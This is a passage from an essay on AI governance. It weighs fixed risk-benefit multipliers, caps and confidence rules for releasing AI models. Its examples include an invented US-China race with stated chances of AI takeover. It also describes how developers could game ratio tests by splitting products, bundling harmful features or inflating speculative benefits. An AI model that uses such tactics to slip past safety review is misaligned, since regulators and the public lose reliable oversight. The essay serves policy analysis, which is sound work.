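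Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, looked for omission bias in parents' decisions about the whooping cough vaccine. They mailed 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine. These readers may have had unusually strong views, so they are a poor guide to parents in general. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute whether the vaccination research shows any preference for omissions or any bias.

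There is better evidence that people make the distinction in moral judgements. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* reports a successful 2020 replication of a 1991 experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron. The 313 participants judged harm from an act more immoral than harm from an omission, and held the person who acted more responsible. The difference was at least 0.45 standard deviations, which is moderately large. Either a bias or a sound moral principle would produce this result.

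Causing harm may seem worse than withholding a benefit partly because of how the choice is worded. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease that threatened 600 lives. One plan had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. 72% chose the certain plan when it was described as saving 200 people, but 22% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. Critics of the distinction suspect that killing seems worse than failing to rescue only because we see killing as a loss and failing to rescue as a missed gain.

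Kamm answers with a case in which everyone faces a loss. A driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for an antidote before poisonous snakes reach the town, and he can get there in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. Running that person over still seems wrong, although all six people stand to lose the lives they have.

Vaccination also differs from the cases that persuade deontologists, because the same child faces the dangers of both the vaccine and the disease. If the vaccine is safer than the disease, refusing it makes that child more likely to die and protects nobody else. It is hard to see a multiplier well above 1 as anything but a bias in that case, at least when the figures are exact. Quinn's argument about people's control of their own bodies is much stronger when the victim is a bystander.

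### Twenty bystanders and 150 patients

The table applies these views to two versions of the medical model. In the first, the 20 deaths are spread evenly among users who know about the risk and accept it. In the second, criminals use the model's instructions to poison 20 bystanders. The table assumes that the figures are exact and that the model has no rival.

| View | The 20 are users | The 20 are bystanders |
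|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Accept | Accept |
| Fixed threshold of 1,000 lives | Accept, because users consent | Reject |
| Sliding scale | Accept, because users consent | Accept only if the multiplier is below 7.5 |
| Only using people is specially wrong | Accept | Accept |
| Hansson's condition | Accept if the system is fair | Reject unless bystanders also gain |
| Ex ante contractualism | Accept | Depends on how concentrated the risk is |

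An ex ante contractualist compares individual people's prospects, not totals. If the danger is spread over 20 million bystanders and the benefit over 20 million patients, each bystander faces a risk of 1 in a million and each patient avoids a risk of 7.5 in a million. A patient therefore has more to lose from a ban than a bystander has from a launch. But if the 20 victims all come from a village of 2,000 people, each villager faces a risk of 1 in 100 and has by far the strongest objection.

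On the ex post version, a poisoned bystander and a patient who dies because the model was unavailable have both lost their lives. Unless killing counts for more than failing to save, their objections are equally strong. Many deontologists would then save the larger group, though some would toss a coin.

The developer could also compensate the bystanders. At the road-death value, a one-in-a-million risk is worth about £2.40, so paying each of 20 million bystanders £5 a year would cost £100 million a year and leave them better off on average. That might satisfy Hansson's condition without any multiplier. But the road-death value is an average, and a bystander who would have refused the £5 still faces a risk they never accepted.

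## Testing a fixed multiplier on AI decisions

Moral arguments can support a multiplier above 1, but they don't determine its size. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested a number in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things a human can. Saunders argued that nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. In his view, benefits 1.1 times the costs would not justify the risk, but benefits 10 times the costs perhaps could, if the developer was confident that its estimates weren't wrong by a factor of 10.

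Besides meeting the margin, the developer would have to count the costs to the rest of society, examine the benefits as rigorously as the risks, and submit its case to independent reviewers.

Saunders began thinking about these principles when OpenAI was drafting its first safety framework. The draft didn't say whether the company would release a model it had rated a "Critical" danger, and a senior executive asked whether the company might sometimes want to. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit not to release such a model unless it first reduced the risk, and OpenAI adopted the commitment.

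He wrote that, ideally, a developer would show that the risk was acceptably low regardless of the model's benefits. He settled for weighing benefits because he feared that nobody would understand AI well enough to show this. But weighing benefits against harm requires estimating the same poorly understood harm, as well as the benefits.

### The objection and the retreat

In the discussion below *Principles for the AGI Race*, one commenter thought a tenfold margin was probably too high and would cripple many developers. The commenter's first example was the theft of research secrets. AI companies do not protect these secrets robustly, so if a thief could do great harm with them, the companies impose a large risk simply by operating. Reaching a ratio of 10 might require so much security spending that responsible developers would not exist. The commenter conceded that a crippling policy could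 still be right.

Another proposal in the thread was to set the number aside and ask how many people without a conflict of interest had thought carefully about the decision, how varied they were, and whether they agreed. The commenter who proposed this would be fairly happy for an American project to proceed if the public knew the situation and researchers around the world had examined the safety case and broadly accepted it, but not if the only experts who had seen it were employees and about ten chosen advisers. Someone replied that public debate is sometimes far from sane.

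Saunders then dropped the tenfold margin for extinction risks. He called a margin "sort of a crutch" and thought he might really want a 95% chance of net benefit, after allowing for the developer's bias. He was still suspicious of any launch whose benefits and harms exactly balanced.

### A rival six times as dangerous

The objector's second example is the strongest case against a multiplier of 10. In it, an American government project expects an 8% chance that its AI will take control from humans, while a Chinese project would have a 50% chance of the same outcome. Independent reviewers with access to both projects consider these figures reasonable.

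If the American project displaces the Chinese one, the chance of a takeover falls from 50% to 8%, or by 42 percentage points. Dividing that benefit by the 8% risk gives a ratio of 5.25, but this counts the American risk twice, once as a reduction in the benefit and once as the harm. Without the subtraction, as with the medical AI model, the ratio is 50 ÷ 8, or 6.25. A rule that requires the benefit to be at least ten times the harm blocks the project either way, leaving the 50% risk in place.

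The rule would also reject any project with a risk above 10%, because the most a project could avert is a rival's 100% risk of causing a takeover. Under the 95% rule that Saunders later preferred, the American project would just pass if errors were typically threefold, but would fail if they were fivefold.

The multiplier matters less here than the choice of baseline. The ratio of 6.25 comes from counting the whole 8% as harm, which fits the objector's view that someone who shoots a man at the same moment as two other shooters bears much of the responsibility for his death. If we count only the American project's marginal risk, its harm is minus 42 points, because the project makes the world safer, and it would pass at any multiplier.

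Both calculations assume that the rival stops. If both projects go ahead and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.92 × 0.5, or 54%, so the American project adds 4 percentage points. Joining the race can also make the rival hurry. Suppose the American project has a 1-in-5 chance of winning, and the competition raises the Chinese risk from 50% to 70%. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 70%, or about 58%.

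### When every developer blames its rivals

The objector assumed that independent reviewers had seen both projects. Real competitors rarely have such reviewers, and each has reasons to think the other is more reckless. Suppose each government estimates its own risk at 8% and the other's at 50%, when both risks are really 30%. Each calculates a ratio of 6.25, although the true ratio is 1. If each estimated its own risk at 4%, the ratio would be 12.5, and both would pass at a multiplier of 10.

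Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that if developers are allowed to take rivals' expected models into account, each can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Companies face the same temptation when they decide how many safeguards to use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 at least six developers' safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. By October 2024 the condition was that a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

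To make this argument honestly, a developer has to know what the rival's model can do, how good the rival's safeguards are, and whether weakening its own safeguards would increase the total risk. Developers struggle to answer the first two questions even about their own models. On the third, Williams and colleagues point out that a terrorist may not know which model is the most dangerous and may simply use the best-known one. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful to an attacker together than either is alone.

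Accidents increase with the number of users, whatever the rival does. Suppose the medical model kills one in a million of its 20 million users each year, and a rival's model kills two in a million. If the developer drops a safeguard and lets its model become as dangerous as the rival's, the developer's model will kill 40 people a year instead of 20.

Saunders thought that anyone who joins a race should write down in advance when they would stop, keep checking how close the rival really is, and seriously try alternatives. An alternative can be worth trying even when it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose talks have a 1-in-5 chance of producing an agreement that holds the risk of a takeover to 1%, and the American project can still go ahead at 8% if they fail. The expected risk is 6.6% with talks and 8% without them, as long as the delay doesn't let the rival win.

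### How small risks add up

Comparing a model with existing ones is often sensible. Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. They want developers to state it in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For models whose weights anyone can download, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing only if they exceed the best closed models. It recommends lighter checks, including self-governance, for those well below the best closed models.

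Comparing each release with existing models saves effort on models that change little, but the baseline rises as the best models improve. Suppose each release is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous model already available. After 24 releases that each use the full allowance, the newest model is nearly ten times as dangerous as the original. If developers had instead compared every release with the original model and set a limit of twice its danger, the eighth release would have failed.

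*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially.

A multiplier helps only partly. If every release has benefits at least ten times the harm it adds, the releases together do too, provided that the harms can be summed, which is not always possible. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at its mine. Every company's marginal harm is therefore zero, and multiplying it by ten changes nothing. Courts in some places would still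 hold all five liable.

A ratio also doesn't limit total risk. Suppose ten developers each release three models a year, and each release adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 3% a year, or 26% over ten years. Every release could pass at a multiplier of 10 if its benefits were enormous, without anyone having decided that a 26% risk was acceptable.

### Gaming the ratio

A developer can also change the result by choosing what counts as one release. Splitting a product into equal parts doesn't change the result under a fixed factor, but it can when the factor rises with the harm. Suppose the factor is 3 for a product expected to cause up to 10 deaths a year and 10 for anything worse. The medical model prevents 150 deaths and causes 20, so it fails because its ratio is only 7.5. If the developer sells it as two products, one for dosing and one for diagnosis, each might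 prevent 75 deaths and cause 10. Each still has a ratio of 7.5 but now needs only 3, so both pass, even though together they cause the same 20 deaths.

Splitting also defeats a limit on each release. If the limit is a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, twenty releases at the limit add up to 1 in 5,000. The regulator can prevent this by applying the limit to the combined risk of everything a developer has on the market.

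A developer can get a harmful feature past a fixed ratio by bundling it with a useful one. A regulator therefore needs to judge each substantial addition separately as well as the whole product. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends retesting the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training, its tools or the way it is released. These tests would give the regulator some of the data it needs to judge each addition.

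Speculative benefits are even easier to exploit. At a multiplier of 10, the medical model would have to prevent more than 200 deaths, but it prevents only 150. The developer could claim a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model will lead to a cure that saves 60,000 people. This adds 60 expected lives saved and raises the ratio to 10.5. If the chance is really 1 in 10,000, the ratio is only 7.8, but nobody could prove which figure is right. Saunders's demand for equal rigour would help. If the approver accepts only trial data as evidence that a safeguard works, the hoped-for cure shouldn't count without comparable evidence.

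A fixed multiplier can favour developers that skew their estimates over honest ones. Suppose one developer halves its estimate of a model's harm and doubles its estimate of the benefits. The ratio of benefits to harm then looks four times as high as it is, so a model with a true ratio of 2.6 passes at a multiplier of 10, while an honest competitor's model with a ratio of 7.5 fails.

Outsiders currently have little chance of catching this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer below 25% on whether it defined the risk it would tolerate in terms outsiders could verify. When Saunders worked at OpenAI, its chief executive was the main judge of whether a model was safe enough to deploy and could override the safety advisers. Anthropic still decides for itself whether a risk report relies on rivals heavily enough to need approval from its board and trust.

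### Five designs and three decisions

The figures below are invented, and the ratios assume that the developer's estimates are unbiased.

| Decision | Benefit | Harm | Ratio | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a cyber-defence tool to everyone | Prevents £8 billion of damage a year | Adds £1 billion of damage a year | 8 | Threefold |
| Release a medical research model that could help someone make a biological weapon | Prevents 10,000 deaths a year | 500 expected deaths a year (a 1-in-20,000 chance of killing 10 million people) | 20 | Tenfold |
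| Automate AI research to overtake a reckless rival | Averts a 50% chance of AI takeover | 8% chance of AI takeover | 6.25 | At least fivefold |

A regulator could judge them with any of these designs:

- **A factor of 1.** The benefits must exceed the harm.
- **A fixed factor of 10.**
- **A factor that rises with severity.** Here it is 3 for damage that society can recover from, 30 if the worst case could kill over a million people, and 100 if humans could permanently lose control.
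- **A confidence requirement.** The approver must be 95% sure that the benefits exceed the harm, which takes a ratio of about 6, 14 or 44 for threefold, fivefold or tenfold errors.
- **A cap with a multiplier beneath it.** A model may add no more than £500 million a year of cyber damage, and no more than a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing over a million people or ending human control. Below the cap, the benefits must be at least 3 times the harm.

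| Design | Cyber-defence tool | Model with biological-weapons uplift | Race to automate research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Fixed factor of 10 | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Rising factor | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| 95% confidence | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Cap and multiplier | Refuse public release | Refuse public release | Refuse |

The fixed factor of 10 gives the wrong result for the first two decisions. It blocks a tool whose harm is financial and fairly well understood, and allows a model that might kill 10 million people. A ratio leaves out how bad the worst case is and how uncertain the estimates are. If the 500 deaths are a median estimate with tenfold uncertainty, the mean harm is about 14 times higher and the true ratio is only 1.4.

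The cap affects public release of the cyber-defence tool most, but the developer could instead sell the tool only to customers it has vetted. The tool would then prevent £6 billion of damage a year and add £200 million, which is under the cap and gives a ratio of 30. The net benefit would fall from £7 billion to £5.8 billion. But opening the tool to everyone else would prevent only another £2 billion of damage and add £800 million. That is a ratio of 2.5, so the wider release would fail a test with a factor of 3 if the developer had to justify it separately.

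*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reaches a similar result with illustrative estimates of cyber damage. As of June 2026, the estimated harm from public access to the most advanced models was above the paper's proposed acceptable range, and only the harm from use inside the company was clearly below it. Access for trusted customers could be acceptable if independent auditors confirmed that safeguards such as identity checks and monitoring worked well enough.

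Restricting access could also allow the biological model to pass under all five designs. If selling it only to vetted laboratories cut the chance of disaster to 1 in 500,000 and still prevented 8,000 deaths a year, the expected harm would be 20 deaths and the ratio would be 400. Under the fixed factor of 10, the developer has no reason to make this change, because the model already passes without it.

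None of the designs handles the race well. A factor of 1 permits racing whenever the rival looks worse, and the others rule it out, which leaves the rival to carry on alone. The cap rules it out because 8% is far above 1 in 100,000. Saunders would probably agree with that refusal in most circumstances. Looking back at the fear that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, he thought that even a 1-in-1,000 chance was likely too high.

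The objector is right that refusing can increase the total risk, but only if the rival would stop and no agreement is possible. A developer cannot establish either condition by itself. Governments could allow an exception in advance for a project that independent reviewers had compared with its rival, and withdraw the exception once the rival fell behind. A cap that bound both countries would be better, because neither project could use the other as an excuse.

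### Who would set and check each design

With a factor of 1, nobody has to choose a multiplier, so the decision depends entirely on the estimates of harm and benefit. Independent reviewers would have to check both, using the developer's internal data. A legislature could set a fixed factor of 10 in one sentence of law, but the reviewers' work would be no easier. The legislature would also have to define which benefits count and which baseline applies, or developers would decide both themselves.

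With a rising factor, the regulator sets the scale, and specialists in biology or computer security have to decide which band a model belongs in. Developers would argue most about cases near a boundary. In the invented scale, lowering the worst-case estimate from 1.1 million deaths to 900,000 could cut the factor from 30 to 3. A smooth scale would give developers less reason to argue over small differences like this, but they would still have an incentive to underestimate deaths.

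A confidence requirement depends on someone stating how large the errors in the estimates are, even though it looks the most scientific. An independent statistician could calculate the errors from past forecasts for the cyber-defence tool, but not for biological disasters or AI takeovers. If the developer may choose the error, it can claim that its estimates are accurate to within a factor of two and cut the required ratio to about 3. The regulator should therefore set a minimum assumed error for each kind of risk.

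Setting a cap means deciding how much danger the public should live with, so government should do it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI. It recommends that, until regulation exists, developers state their own tolerance openly and consult the public about it.

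Reviewers would need benefit estimates only for models that had already met the cap, much as HSE weighs costs and benefits only below its limit for unacceptable risk.

The regulator would also have to add up the risks from all developers, because no company can see its competitors' unreleased models. Ziosi and colleagues point out that methods for adding up risks are undeveloped even for a single model, since cyber damage, deaths and lost public trust have no common unit. Separate caps for each kind of danger would avoid some of this problem. If the industry's total allowance for biological disasters were 1 in 10,000 a year, ten models, each at a limit of 1 in 100,000, would use all of it, and the regulator would have to decide whether an eleventh could launch.
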